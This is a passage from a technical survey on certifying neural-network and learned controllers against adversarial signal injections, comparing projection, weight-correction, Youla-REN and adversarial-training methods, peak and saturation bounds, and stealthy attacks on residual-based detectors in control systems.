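| Microgrid | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / unstable | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.61 / 8.91 |
| Linear, with L2 gain bound | 165 / 206 | 114 / 143 | 115 / 145 | 125 / 158 |

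The projected network was never unstable, and in normal operation its control cost was always lower than the linear controller's. But a stable network could still have a high cost under attack. On the microgrid, the attacked network's cost was nine times that of the attacked linear controller.

Only the method in the last row certifies an L2 gain. The other four certify that the state decays exponentially under disturbances whose size is limited, at each instant, by the state and the command. In the last row's test, even the plain network stayed stable under attack, and it beat the projected network in both conditions. That test showed no benefit from the guarantee, which raised the control cost by about 10%.

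The proofs also assume that the command changes continuously, but the simulations updated it in steps. For the cart and the quadrotor, Donti and colleagues fitted the limits on the modelling error to a grid of sample points, so the certificates for those two systems depend on an approximation.

### Correcting the weights

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, correct the controller's weights during training, so the finished controller needs no extra layer. Each round has three steps:

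1. A reinforcement learning step changes the weights.
2. A semidefinite program searches for a storage function that certifies the new controller. If it finds one, the next round begins.
3. Otherwise, further programs move the controller to a nearby one that has a certificate.

The last step searches over the weights and V together, and a change of variables makes this problem convex. In the example loop with a linear policy of slope k and V = px², the dissipation inequality contains the product pk. If we call this product q and treat it as an unknown in its own right, the condition for γ = 1 becomes

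q ≥ (p + 1)²/2

The pairs (p, q) that satisfy this condition form a convex set, and the slope is k = q/p. Suppose a learning step leaves k = 1.5, which gives a gain of 2, and the last storage function had p = 1. The nearest allowed point to (1, 1.5) is about (0.80, 1.61), which gives k = 2.03. A slope of 2 would have been enough, so the correction overshoots slightly. To limit this overshoot in larger problems, the method keeps only the storage function from this calculation. It then finds, among the controllers that this function certifies, the one closest to the original weights.

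Junnarkar and colleagues prove that, for a fixed description of the plant's uncertainty, the convex problem obtained by the change of variables has a solution exactly when some controller with as many internal states as the plant satisfies the original condition with a quadratic V.

The first test of the method used a pendulum with the same mass and length as the one in the 2026 certification study, and a controller with 16 tanh neurons. The certificate covered only stability, and the reward penalised only the motor's effort. Networks without a constraint learned to output zero and let the pendulum fall. The constrained network kept it upright with a tenth of the effort penalty of a linear controller with the same guarantee, although it took longer to settle. With 32 neurons, the average penalty was 0.27 of the maximum, compared with 0.05 for 16, because training became unstable.

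The second test did certify an L2 gain. A 1 kg cart carries a flexible metal rod, 1 m long, with a 0.1 kg mass on top, and the controller measures only the position of the tip. Junnarkar and colleagues trained the controller on a model in which the rod bends, but certified the gain on a simpler model with a rigid rod and an uncertain component large enough to include the bending. They give the certified gain from an injected force to the cart's position and velocity as 0.99, but in their formula this number multiplies the injection's energy, so γ is √0.99, or about 0.995. The constrained network achieved almost as much reward as an unconstrained network of the same type, and much more than a linear controller with the same bound.

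The same group used this method to train controllers for a stability margin, which measures how far the plant can depart from its model before the loop becomes unstable. US aviation rules for large aircraft include such margins. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) trains for a disk margin, which allows for simultaneous errors in the strength and timing of the command. This margin covers any scaling of the command between 0.70 and 1.43, or a phase shift of up to 20 degrees.

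A disk margin is closely related to an L2 gain bound. The proof places an unknown component between the controller and the plant and shows that the loop stays stable whenever that component's L2 gain is below 0.353. The component may be nonlinear and time-varying, so the margin also covers an attacker who keeps rescaling the commands within the permitted range. Unlike the gain test, the disk margin test used a rigid rod with no separate allowance for bending.

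Out of a possible 4,000, the network with the margin earned a reward of about 2,250, a linear controller with the same margin earned 1,500, and unconstrained networks earned 3,000. The gap between the network with the margin and the unconstrained networks overstates how much performance the guarantee sacrifices. Half of the available reward is for using little force, so a controller that never pushes the cart earns at least 2,000. In the gain experiment, which used the same reward, the unconstrained networks did not stabilise the cart at all. The comparison with the linear controller is more informative because both controllers had to stabilise the cart.

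### Building stability into the structure

Barbara and colleagues use a structure in which every setting of the weights gives a stable loop, rather than using projection to repair a controller damaged by training. A conventional base controller stabilises the plant. An observer simulates the plant as it runs, corrects the simulation using the measurements, and predicts the sensor readings. The learned part receives the prediction error and adds its output to the base controller's command.

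This arrangement extends a method that Youla and others developed for linear controllers. The learned part is a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which is stable for any parameter values, so ordinary gradient training works without a projection. The combination is called a Youla-REN.

In the example loop, let the base controller be −2y, where y = x + v is the measurement, and let q be the output of the learned part. A suitable observer is

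x̂' = x̂ + u + 2(y − x̂)

Subtracting this from the plant's equation gives the error e = x − x̂, which obeys

e' = −e + d − 2v

The command u has cancelled, because it enters the plant and the observer in the same way. The learned part can therefore never react to the effects of its own output, and no feedback loop runs through it. For an injection at the command, ‖e‖ ≤ ‖d‖. If the learned part has gain g, then ‖q‖ ≤ g‖d‖, and since x' = −x + d + q,

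‖x‖ ≤ (1 + g)‖d‖

This is finite no matter how large g is. If the learned part received the measurement instead, a gain of 1 would be enough to stop the state from returning to zero.

The structure guarantees that the gain is finite, but not that it is small. To prove γ = 1.5 this way, a designer has to limit g to 0.5. The bound can also be loose. For example, choosing q = −e cancels most of a slow injection and reduces the true gain from 1 to 1/2, but the formula only gives a bound of 2.

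The strength of the theorems' guarantees depends on the plant and on what the sensors measure. In the table, "incremental stability" means the loop is contracting and has a finite incremental gain. The disturbances include signals added to the measurement, so they cover both injection channels.

| Plant | Learned part | Proved for the loop | Does the structure include every controller with this property? |
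|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Incrementally stable | Incremental stability | Yes |
| Nonlinear, exact state measurement | Incrementally stable | Incremental stability | Yes |
| Nonlinear, partial or noisy measurement | Finite gain | Finite gain | Yes, if the base controller itself has finite gain |
| Nonlinear, partial or noisy measurement | Incrementally stable | A weaker "d-tube" property | Not in general |

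The d-tube property limits the difference between two responses to a multiple of the difference between their inputs, plus a multiple of the total size of the unknown disturbances in both runs. The loop responds smoothly to known inputs, such as a target, but its response to an attack is only bounded. In the earlier case of a load of norm 25 and an attack of norm 0.01, the extra term is proportional to about 50, so this property limits the effect of the attack no better than an ordinary gain bound. The loop from the previous section that settled into different motions from different starting points has this property.

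All four results assume that, without disturbances, the observer reproduces the plant exactly. Suppose the true plant is x' = 1.5x + u + d but the observer still uses x' = x + u. The error equation becomes e' = −e + 0.5x + d − 2v, and the learned part can now affect its own input through x. The gain from q to x is 2 and the gain from x to e is 1/2, so the small-gain theorem requires g < 1. At g = 1, choosing q = e does stop the state from returning to zero.

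Barbara and colleagues ran three simulated experiments. The first used a nonlinear plant with three states and an objective that penalized only the size of the command, so the policy that minimized it was to do nothing and let the plant go unstable. The Youla-REN reduced the objective and kept the loop stable, even though the objective did not reward stability.

The second was a linear problem whose optimal controller is known to lie very close to unstable ones. The Youla-REN came near the optimal cost. A REN that acted on the measurements never did, and some of its policies looked stable over the length of a training run but diverged when the simulation continued, so their training cost did not reveal the instability.

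The third experiment introduced model error. The plant was a linearised cart with a 10 m pole whose mass ranged from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, while the base controller assumed 0.2 kg. The researchers constrained the learned part with a small-gain condition that allowed more amplification at some frequencies than at others. The resulting policy was stable for every mass in that range and performed almost as well as a time-invariant controller designed for the true mass. An unconstrained recurrent network was unstable for light poles.

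This experiment also shows why the prediction error is a better input than the measurement. The added command affects the prediction error much less, so the small-gain condition allows the learned part a higher gain. Based on the published settings, the learned part could amplify its input about 230 times as much as a network acting on the measurement could, at every frequency. The version limited to the measurement performed far worse.

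### Training against an adversary

The methods so far need equations for the plant, which are hard to obtain for a robot whose feet strike the ground. Adversarial training needs only a simulator. A second network learns injections that raise the cost, while the controller learns to withstand them. The two networks are learning to play the H-infinity game described earlier by trial and error. *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (Lee and Lee, 2025) applies this approach to quadrotor control.

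The result is evidence that the controller meets a gain bound, but it doesn't prove it, because the adversary finds only some harmful injections and the bound must cover all of them. If training restricts the adversary to small injections, even a perfect adversary can underestimate the gain, and for the one-neuron network the estimate would be too low by a factor of about three. A learned adversary may also settle on a poor strategy, so that the controller is trained against the wrong attack.

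In Donti and colleagues' tests on the linear plant with the gain bound, the adversarially trained network did slightly better on the control objective than the projected network, with and without an attack. But in three of their seven test systems, the adversarially trained network became unstable under an attack designed after training, and it often became unstable during training as well.

In addition to projection, Junnarkar and colleagues tried adding a penalty for violating the certificate's conditions to the training objective, which avoids solving semidefinite programs during training. A finished controller that passes the usual check is still certified. On the pendulum, this worked about as well as projection. On the flexible rod, a penalty strong enough to produce a certificate kept the controller close to its starting point, with about a quarter of the reward that projection achieved.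 Weaker penalties gave higher rewards but no certificate.

Adversarial training is most advanced on legged robots. *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* (Long, Yu et al., 2024) trained a policy for a four-legged robot against a network that chose external forces based on the robot's current state. Random pushes rarely have the direction and strength to bring a robot close to falling, so training on them covers few difficult cases. A constraint during training limits the ratio of the robot's cost to the intensity of the forces. This resembles a gain bound, but training enforces it on simulated experience and does not prove it for every force. The policy worked on real robots, both walking on four legs and on the hind legs alone.

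Some hardware tests of disturbance rejection involve neither an adversary nor a gain. *HWC-Loco* (2025) presents a humanoid controller that switches to a separate recovery policy after a disturbance. The researchers applied random forces of up to 200 N to each part of the body in simulation, then tested the real robot with external forces. Such a test shows that the robot can recover from the pushes it received, but an attacker would look for pushes it cannot recover from. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues explain that such pushes are hard to find because a learned walking controller's failures are rare among a vast number of possible sequences. They propose a computational search for these failures as a first step towards quantitative verification.

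### Choosing between the methods

The experiments used different plants and rewards, so their performance figures can't be ranked against one another. The methods differ more clearly in what they require.

| Method | What is proved | Plant model needed | Main computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project each command | A chosen γ for plant injections | Linear equations, for the gain version | A projection at every time step |
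| Project the weights | A chosen γ for every plant the model allows | Linear equations plus a bounded uncertain part | Semidefinite programs during training |
| Youla-REN | A finite gain | An accurate model with an observer, or a bound on the model's error | An observer and an equation to solve at every time step |
| Adversarial training | Nothing without a separate check | A simulator | Training a second network |

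The time needed to project commands depends on the shape of the allowed set. For the quadrotor, where the correction is a single ReLU, projection lengthened training from 131 minutes to 159. For the cart with a pole, which needs an iterative solver, it lengthened training from 87 minutes to 690. The controller also ran more slowly. On the linear plant with the gain bound, 50 simulated episodes took 64 seconds on a laptop instead of one second, which could make the method too slow for a fast machine with a small processor.

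Projecting the weights avoids that delay but limits the network's size. The computation in the projection step grows with the sixth power of the combined number of states and neurons, so doubling that total multiplies the computation by 64. Junnarkar and colleagues used controllers with 16 neurons in their main tests. Correcting the weights less often saves time, but correcting them every 20 steps raised the pendulum controller's cost from 0.02 to 0.23 of the maximum.

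A Youla-REN can be trained at larger scale because it needs no semidefinite programs, although solving its internal equation becomes slow for large networks. It suits a plant that already has a good conventional controller and observer. A designer who needs a particular γ still has to limit the learned part's gain or certify that the closed loop meets the bound after training.

All the experiments described here with proved guarantees were in simulation, while the walking robots were tested on hardware but had no proved gain bound. For a plant simple enough to model, a designer can combine the two methods by training against an adversary inside a projected or Youla structure. The training then improves performance under likely attacks, and the bound still holds if the adversary fails to find the worst one.

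## Peaks, lasting injections and actuator limits

Most safety limits apply at every instant. A tank overflows the first time its level passes the rim, even if the average level stays low. An L2 gain bounds only the output's energy, so the output can still have brief, large peaks.

### How large a peak one unit of energy can cause

A simple filter, which engineers write as a/(s + a), shows how far apart the two measures can be:

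z' = −az + ad

The output z follows the injection d with a lag of about 1/a. The system multiplies the amplitude of a sine wave of frequency ω by a/√(a² + ω²). This factor peaks at 1 when ω = 0, so the L2 gain is 1 for every a.

To find the largest value of z, write it as a weighted sum of past injections. Starting from rest,

z(T) = ∫₀ᵀ a e^(−a(T−t)) d(t) dt

The energy of the weight a e^(−a(T−t)) is at most a/2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |z(T)| ≤ √(a/2) ‖d‖. An attacker can get arbitrarily close to this bound with an injection of the same shape as the weight, which grows exponentially until time T and then stops. With a = 200 and one unit of energy, the injection rises to 20 and the output to 10. The spike lasts about a hundredth of a time unit, so the output energy is only about 0.5, well within the gain bound.

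The plant in the example loop behaves the same way when the attacker is at the sensor. With a linear policy of slope k, the loop is x' = −(k − 1)x − kv, and the same calculation gives a largest peak of k/√(2(k − 1)) per unit of energy.

| Slope k | L2 gain from the sensor | Largest peak from one unit of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.63 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 3.24 |
| 201 | 1.005 | 10.05 |

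A designer who minimised only the L2 gain from the sensor would keep making the policy steeper, but above a slope of 2, every increase in slope makes the worst peak larger.

### Getting a peak bound from the storage function

The proof of the gain bound drops V(x(T)) from the dissipation inequality. To bound the peak, keep that term and drop the output energy instead:

V(x(T)) ≤ V(x(0)) + γ² ∫₀ᵀ |d|² dt

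In the example loop, V = x² and γ = 1, so an injection of energy E at the command cannot push x² above E if the loop starts from rest. For the filter, the storage function that proves γ = 1 is V = z²/a. This gives z² ≤ aE, so the peak is at most about 14.1 when a = 200 and E = 1. Because the storage function depends on a and the gain does not, anyone who needs to bound peaks should ask for V as well as γ.

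These bounds are somewhat loose, because the same V also has to account for the output energy. If only the peak matters, it is enough to find a V whose rate of change never exceeds d². For the example loop, V = 2x² works:

V' ≤ −4x² + 4xd = d² − (d − 2x)² ≤ d²

Hence x² ≤ E/2. The energy-to-peak gain is the largest possible ratio of the output's peak to the injection's L2 norm. In this loop it is at most 1/√2, or about 0.71, for every policy between 2y and 4y, and it equals 1/√2 for π(y) = 2y.

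*LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) gives the matrix version for linear loops, called the generalized H₂ norm. The energy-to-peak gain is below μ exactly when some V = xᵀPx keeps V' below μ|d|² and |z|² below μV. The first condition limits how fast an injection can raise V, and the second limits how large the output can be at a given V. Both conditions are linear in P and μ, so a semidefinite program can find the smallest μ. *Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm* (2023) instead computes this gain from a single linear equation. For the filter, that equation is −2aQ + a² = 0, which gives Q = a/2 and a gain of √Q.

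### Injections that never stop

Suppose an attacker adds a constant d = 0.1 to the command for 10,000 seconds, taking one time unit as a second. The injection's energy is 0.1² × 10,000 = 100, so the energy-to-peak gain bounds x by √50, or about 7.1. With π(y) = 2y, x never exceeds 0.1. The bound keeps growing for as long as the attack lasts, because the energy includes old injections in full even though their effect on x has died away.

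A better bound discounts them. Since V = x² in this loop, V' ≤ d² − x² is the same as V' ≤ −V + d², and integrating gives

x(T)² ≤ e^(−T) x(0)² + ∫₀ᵀ e^(−(T−t)) d(t)² dt

The weights in the integral add up to less than 1, so if |d| never exceeds D and the loop starts from rest, |x| never exceeds D either. The peak gain, which is the worst ratio of the output's largest value to the injection's largest value, is therefore at most 1. For the constant injection, the bound on |x| equals the true value, 0.1. For an injection at the sensor, the same argument starts from V' ≤ 4v² − x² and gives a peak gain of at most 2.

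This step requires V to be at most some multiple of |z|², which can fail if the output omits part of the state.

*Minimizing transients via the Kreiss system norm* proves that the peak gain of a linear loop with n poles and p inputs is at most (2n + 1)√p times its L2 gain. This factor is 3 for a loop with one state and one input, but at least 31 for a loop with 15 states, such as the four-aircraft formation described earlier when its policy is linear.

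Which peak bound is tighter depends on how long the command pulse lasts. For a pulse of height A and length T, the energy-based bound is A√(T/2) and the height-based bound is A, so the energy-based bound is tighter when T is less than 2 time units. For the jolt of height 10 that lasts 0.01 time units, the energy-based bound is 0.71 and the height-based bound is 10, while the true peak with π(y) = 2y is 0.10.

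Control theorists have studied peak gains since the 1980s, at first for plants whose equations were known exactly. Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues (2022), in *Robust peak-to-peak gain analysis using integral quadratic constraints*, extended the discounting argument to linear systems with an uncertain component. In discrete time, the storage function has to satisfy

V(next) ≤ ρV + c|d|²

for some discount ρ between 0 and 1. The discounts add up to at most 1/(1 − ρ), so V never exceeds cD²/(1 − ρ). For each ρ, a semidefinite program finds the best bound, and a search over ρ finds the best overall. The method also yields an ellipsoid that contains every state the system can reach.

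The uncertain component must satisfy a discounted quadratic constraint. Any constraint that holds at every instant qualifies, including those that describe tanh and ReLU neurons, so the method should also apply to a neural-network policy. Schwenkel and colleagues point out that most earlier work using integral quadratic constraints to bound reachable states assumed finite-energy disturbances and did not cover lasting ones.

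*Multi-objective robust controller synthesis with integral quadratic constraints in discrete-time* (Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) turns the same group's earlier analysis into a design method that minimises the L2 gain, the energy-to-peak gain, the peak gain or a mixture of them. A mixture is useful when reducing one gain increases another, as happens at the sensor of the example plant.

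### Certifying a policy against attacks of limited height

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2020), in *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, limit only the size of each change an attacker makes to the signals, not the attack's total energy. The attacker can therefore alter the signals at every step indefinitely. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) had presented their method and experiments a year earlier.

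The method searches for ranges that the signals can never leave:

1. Choose a trial range for the measurement.
2. Use a neural-network verifier to bound the commands that the policy can output for measurements in that range.
3. Use the plant's peak gains to compute the range of measurements that those commands and the attack can cause.
4. If the new range fits inside the trial range, stop. Otherwise, enlarge the trial range and repeat.

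The result is a proof because each measurement depends only on the injections and earlier commands, so if every signal has stayed within its range so far, the next one will too. The ranges therefore form an invariant set, like the pendulum's certified region.

An unstable plant has no finite peak gains, so Wang, Weng and Daniel first move a linear part of the policy into the plant, as was done with 3y in the small-gain argument. A modelling error can be included as another signal with its own range.

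The method works even for some policies that have no finite L2 gain. For example, a digital controller might compute 3y and round the result to the nearest multiple of 0.4. The command is zero while |x| is below 0.067, so after even the slightest injection the state grows to 0.067 and stays there, which makes the output energy infinite. But the rounding error never exceeds 0.2, and x' = −2x + input has a peak gain of 1/2, so an injection of height D keeps |x| at or below (D + 0.2)/2. The certificate proves that the state stays bounded, but not that it returns to zero. Wang, Weng and Daniel argue that this difference hardly matters during an attack, since the state would be away from zero in either case.

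#### The cart-pole experiment

The test system was the standard cart-pole simulation, in which a cart moves back and forth to keep a pole upright. The policy was a three-layer ReLU network with 16 neurons per hidden layer. Wang, Weng and Daniel had to change the training reward because many policies with a perfect score became unstable when the simulation ran longer than a training episode. The attacker could alter only the pole's measured angle, and the safety limit applied to the true angle.

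The researchers compared the new method with a small-gain certificate that describes the policy by a Lipschitz bound. The largest attack the small-gain certificate could cover was a measurement error of 0.014 degrees. Above that, its conditions failed however far the pole was allowed to move. With a safety limit of 0.7 degrees on the true angle, the new method certified errors of up to 0.074 degrees, 5.3 times as large. The comparison favoured the small-gain certificate, because the researchers estimated its Lipschitz bound by sampling, which can only underestimate it. They also proved that the new method succeeds whenever the small-gain certificate does.

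Wang, Weng and Daniel then designed an attack to test how close to the limit the pole could get. In a linear system, the worst injection with a limited peak is always at full strength, and its sign at each moment matches the sign of the effect that a positive injection at that moment would have on the final state. They applied this rule to the loop, leaving out the nonlinear part of the policy. The table shows how far the true angle moved when the measurement error was at most 0.07 degrees.

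| Injection | Largest change in the true angle |
|---|---|
| Random, one million steps | 0.073° |
| Designed, 2,500 steps | 0.44° |
| Certified limit | 0.70° |

The designed attack lasted 50 seconds and worked by exciting the loop's resonance. It moved the pole six times as far as the random injections did, about 29 standard deviations beyond their mean. The true worst case lies between 0.44 and 0.70 degrees, so the certified limit is at most 60% too high.

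The factor of five comes from one small policy and one attacked measurement, and the certified errors are tiny. The main comparison also used a linearised model of the cart and pole. In a second experiment, the researchers fitted a linear model to data from the nonlinear simulation and estimated its error by resampling. With 100 episodes of 30 steps each, the certificate was almost as strong as with the true linearised model. This certificate holds only with high probability because the error estimate was statistical.

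### Input-to-state stability

A loop can remain bounded under every bounded injection without having a finite gain. Eduardo Sontag introduced the usual definition of this property, input-to-state stability, in 1989. It requires that

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + g(largest |d|)

for every injection and every initial state. The function β fades to zero over time, and g is an increasing curve that starts at zero. *Input-to-state Stable Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Realtime Feasibility* (2026) describes the consequence: under a bounded input, the state ends up in a set whose size depends on the bound, and if the input dies away, so does the state. In the example loop, |x(t)| ≤ e^(−t)|x(0)| + largest |d|, so g is a straight line of slope 1.

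When g is not a straight line, input-to-state stability can be much weaker than a gain bound. In the system x' = −x³ + d, a constant injection d moves the state to the cube root of d. An injection of 1,000 moves x to 10, but an injection of 0.001 moves it to 0.1, which is a hundred times the injection. The ratio of x to d grows without limit as d shrinks, so neither the peak gain nor the L2 gain is finite. A proof of input-to-state stability therefore helps a defender only if it gives g explicitly, so that the defender can bound the effect of the largest injection the attacker can make.

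A storage function V that certifies an L2 gain γ usually also proves input-to-state stability. If the output is the whole state x, then V' ≤ γ²|d|² − |x|², where d is the injection, so V falls whenever |x| exceeds γ|d|. If V also grows without bound as |x| does, an injection of bounded amplitude cannot drive the state to infinity.

Recent methods for neural-network controllers prove such bounds on limited regions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* trains a policy together with a function V that must decrease under every permitted disturbance, except in a small ball around the resting point. A region where V is below some level is then invariant, and the state settles near the ball. In the example loop, with |d| at most D, V = x² decreases whenever |x| exceeds D, so the ball has radius D.

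The permitted disturbance may grow with the state, so it can cover modelling errors as well as attacks. It acts on the plant, not the sensor. However, the policies have a known Lipschitz bound L, so a sensor injection of height h can change the command by at most Lh. A designer could include that change in the disturbance if the plant responds linearly to the command.

Wang, Wu and Singh (2026), in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates*, studied tasks in which a controller must reach a goal without entering an unsafe region. An attacker or a modelling error can shift the state by a limited amount after every step. If the certificate V falls by at least ε at each undisturbed step and has Lipschitz bound L, it still falls whenever the shift is smaller than ε/L. They therefore penalised L during training. On a pendulum, this raised the largest certified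 shift from 0.0015 to 0.0084.

Their tests also show that random noise can be a misleading test of robustness. Shifts of up to 0.05 in random directions never made any of the pendulum controllers fail. But when an attacker chose the directions, shifts of 0.01 made the ordinary controller fail in 61% of runs and the controller with the best certificate fail in 30%. Wang, Wu and Singh did not study altered measurements or commands.

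### Actuator limits

The gain bounds for the example loop assume that the actuator can deliver any command. Suppose instead that it clips every command to between −1 and 1. With π(y) = 2y, the loop becomes

x' = x − sat(2x) + d

where sat(y) is y limited to that range. Above x = 1, the plant grows faster than the strongest command can correct, so the state moves away even after the injection stops. No policy can bring it back.

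To find how much energy an attacker needs to get there, let r(x) be the speed at which the loop pulls the state back when there is no injection. This is x up to x = 1/2, where clipping begins, and 1 − x from there to x = 1. Then x' = d − r, and

d² = (x' + r)² = (x' − r)² + 4rx'

Integrating from rest until the state reaches 1 gives

∫ d² dt = ∫ (x' − r)² dt + 4 ∫₀¹ r(x) dx

The graph of r is a triangle of base 1 and height 1/2, so its area is 1/4 and the last term is 1. An injection with energy below 1 can therefore never bring x to 1. An attacker who sets d slightly above 2r makes the other integral almost zero and pushes x past 1 with energy just over 1. Even a crude attack comes close to this bound. A constant injection of 0.7 for slightly more than 2.5 time units also pushes x past 1, with energy 1.23.

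After that the output grows without limit, so no finite L2 gain holds for every injection. The function V = 2x² shows that an injection with energy of at most 1/2 keeps |x| at or below 1/2, where no clipping occurs, so γ = 1 still holds for these small injections. As the injection energy approaches 1, the attacker can hold the state near x = 1 for longer and longer, and the worst ratio of output energy to injection energy grows without limit. An injection of energy 0.9998 can cause an output energy of about 6.4.

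No policy, however it is trained, can raise this threshold above 2, because an attacker who sets d slightly above 2(1 − x) overpowers even the strongest command and needs only slightly more energy than 2. For a linear policy of slope k, clipped in the same way, the threshold is 2(k − 1)/k, which is 1.5 at k = 4 and approaches 2 as k increases.

The threshold also depends on where the signal enters. The calculation above adds d after the clipping, as an outside force would. *L_p-stabilization of integrator chains subject to input saturation using Lyapunov-based homogeneous design* (2014) distinguishes this case from a disturbance added before the clipping. An attacker who alters the command on its way to the actuator causes the second kind of disturbance, because the actuator clips the altered command. With π(y) = 2y, the threshold is then 2 instead of 1. For an injection at the sensor it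 is only 1/2, because v = −x hides the deviation from the controller while the plant's own dynamics make it grow.

#### Which plants a limited actuator can stabilise

The example is typical of unstable plants. *Global stabilization of classes of linear control systems* (2015) gives the general result that a limited actuator can stabilise a linear plant from every starting state if and only if the plant has no eigenvalue with a positive real part and an unlimited actuator could stabilise it. Such an eigenvalue causes exponential growth, as in x' = x.

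*On ISS-Lyapunov functions for infinite-dimensional linear control systems subject to saturations* (2017) states the requirement too strictly when it says that the plant must be stable on its own. A mass that slides without friction drifts forever after a push, so it is not stable, but a limited force can bring it to rest from any position and speed.

Even for plants that meet the condition, a good controller may fail once its output is clipped. For example, a clipped linear controller cannot guarantee stability from every starting state in a chain of three or more integrators, where each state is the rate of change of the next. Global finite gain under clipping is possible for some plants, but the first general solution needed a controller whose gains vary with the state.

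For an unstable plant, any guarantee has to be local. *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls* (2019) proves one for an unstable diffusion process. If the state and the injection are small enough, the command never reaches its limit, so the loop behaves like an unclipped linear one and its response stays bounded. This argument applies only to the region without clipping. In the example loop without an injection, that region is |x| ≤ 1/2, although every state with |x| below 1 recovers.

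A quadratic constraint that holds only in part of the state space can recover the rest. *Regional stability conditions for recurrent neural network-based control systems* (2024) uses such a constraint, which Gomes da Silva and Tarbouriech proposed in 2005. Let q be the part of the command that the actuator cuts off, so that the example loop without an injection is x' = −x + q. The constraint is

q(2x − q + hx) ≥ 0 whenever |hx| ≤ 1

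and the designer can choose h freely. Taking h = −1 gives q(x − q) ≥ 0 for |x| ≤ 1. With V = x²,

V' = −2x² + 2xq = −2(x − q)² − 2q(x − q) ≤ −2(x − q)²

The right-hand side is negative for any nonzero x between −1 and 1, so the method certifies the entire region from which the loop can recover. Because the constraint is quadratic, it fits into the same semidefinite programs as the constraints on the neurons.

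#### Including the limit in the certificate

A certificate that ignores clipping can be wrong when an attack is strongest. For the example plant, the projection layer of Donti and colleagues requires a command of magnitude at least 2|x|. If the actuator is limited to magnitude 1, it cannot meet that requirement when |x| > 1/2. *From Asymptotic to Designer-Assigned-Time Control* (2026), a review of controllers with guaranteed settling times, recommends that a certificate specify the actuator's magnitude and rate limits, how long clipping may last, and whether the guarantee applies to the computed command or the command the plant receives.

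One remedy is to build the clipping into the network. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this because checking the command limits during verification takes a lot of computation, and penalising violations during training interferes with learning to stabilise the plant. The verified controller respects the limits by construction, but this does not enlarge the set of states from which a weak actuator can recover the plant.

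The pendulum certificate of Junnarkar and colleagues also includes the torque limit. The injection must be limited too, because it can oppose the motor. Without an injection, the motor can hold the arm almost horizontal, but against the largest permitted injection it can hold the arm no further than about 66 degrees from upright. The certificate therefore needs its invariance condition as well as the gain bound.

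### Limits that need a reachable or invariant set

An L2 gain is enough to guarantee a limit on accumulated or average error. Guaranteeing a limit on the state at every instant requires a set of states that the loop provably cannot leave. This can be a reachable set, which contains every state that the permitted injections can produce within a given period, or an invariant set, which works for all time. The table lists the proof that suits each kind of limit.

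| What must stay within limits | What limits the attacker | Suitable proof |
|---|---|---|
| Total or average error | Energy or average power | L2 gain |
| Largest excursion | Total energy | Storage function or energy-to-peak gain |
| Largest excursion | Height at every instant | Peak gain or invariant set |
| Distance from a point of no return | Height and duration | Reachable set that includes actuator limits |

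In the clipped loop with π(y) = 2y, suppose d enters after the clipping and |d| never exceeds D, where D is below 1/2. At x = 1 − D, the strongest injection can hold the state in place but cannot push it outward, so the interval |x| ≤ 1 − D is invariant. With D = 0.1, a state that starts at 0.9 could stay there forever, but any state that starts closer to zero ends up within 0.1 of zero.

For D above 1/2, a lasting injection eventually pushes the state past 1, so no invariant set can prove the loop safe. A reachable set may still prove it safe if the attack has to end. For example, an injection of height 0.7 that lasts at most 2 time units moves the state from rest to at most 0.72, and the loop recovers from there. A defender can rely on that proof only if they can detect the attack and cut it off in time.

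## Injections chosen to avoid detection

Most attack detectors come from the older field of fault detection, as Murguia, Shames and colleagues (2018) explain in *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems*. An observer, the same kind of running simulation that a Youla-REN uses, predicts each measurement. The residual is the difference between the received measurement and the prediction. Noise keeps the residual from being exactly zero, so the detector raises an alarm only when the residual's current size, running sum or total energy crosses a threshold. An attack is stealthy if it keeps the monitored quantity below that threshold. A lower threshold catches smaller attacks but causes more false alarms.

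For the example loop, take the observer

x̂' = x̂ + u + 3(y − x̂),  r = y − x̂

where y = x + v is the measurement that arrives, u is the command the controller sent, and r is the residual.

The L2 gain doesn't account for whether an injection triggers the alarm. The worst command injection in the example loop is a long, constant push, which also shifts every measurement, so a detector may well catch it early. The L2 gain also measures damage relative to injected energy, but an attacker who rewrites data packets is limited by the risk of detection, not by energy. Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020) conclude in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* that neither robust control nor ordinary fault detection is enough, because both were designed for unintentional failures.

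### The output-to-output gain

*Strategic Stealthy Attacks* (Teixeira, Sandberg and Johansson, 2015) measures damage per unit of residual. Its output-to-output gain is the largest output energy an attacker can cause in a system that starts at rest, while keeping the residual energy at or below 1. Replacing the residual with the injection in this definition gives the square of the L2 gain.

The proof method carries over too. If a non-negative V satisfies

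V' ≤ Γ|r|² − |z|²

then the output energy from rest is at most Γ times the residual energy. For a linear loop, a semidefinite program finds the smallest such Γ, which is exactly the output-to-output gain.

The example loop has a finite gain of this kind for command injections. As before, let k be the number between 2 and 4 by which the policy multiplies its measurement. With V = 2x̂²,

4r² − x² − V' = 3(r + (2k − 7)x̂/3)² + 4(k − 2)(8 − k)x̂²/3

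The right-hand side is never negative, so the energy of x is at most four times the residual energy, no matter how much the attacker injects. The bound is tight for π(y) = 2y, where a constant injection d moves x to d and the residual to d/2.

### An injection that leaves almost no residual

A loop can have a finite L2 gain and an infinite output-to-output gain. Suppose an injection v produces the output z and the residual r through

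z' = −2z + v,  r = v − 3z

In engineers' notation, the injection reaches the output through 1/(s + 2) and the residual through (s − 1)/(s + 2). If the attacker injects v = e^t from rest, the solution is

z = (e^t − e^(−2t))/3,  r = e^(−2t)

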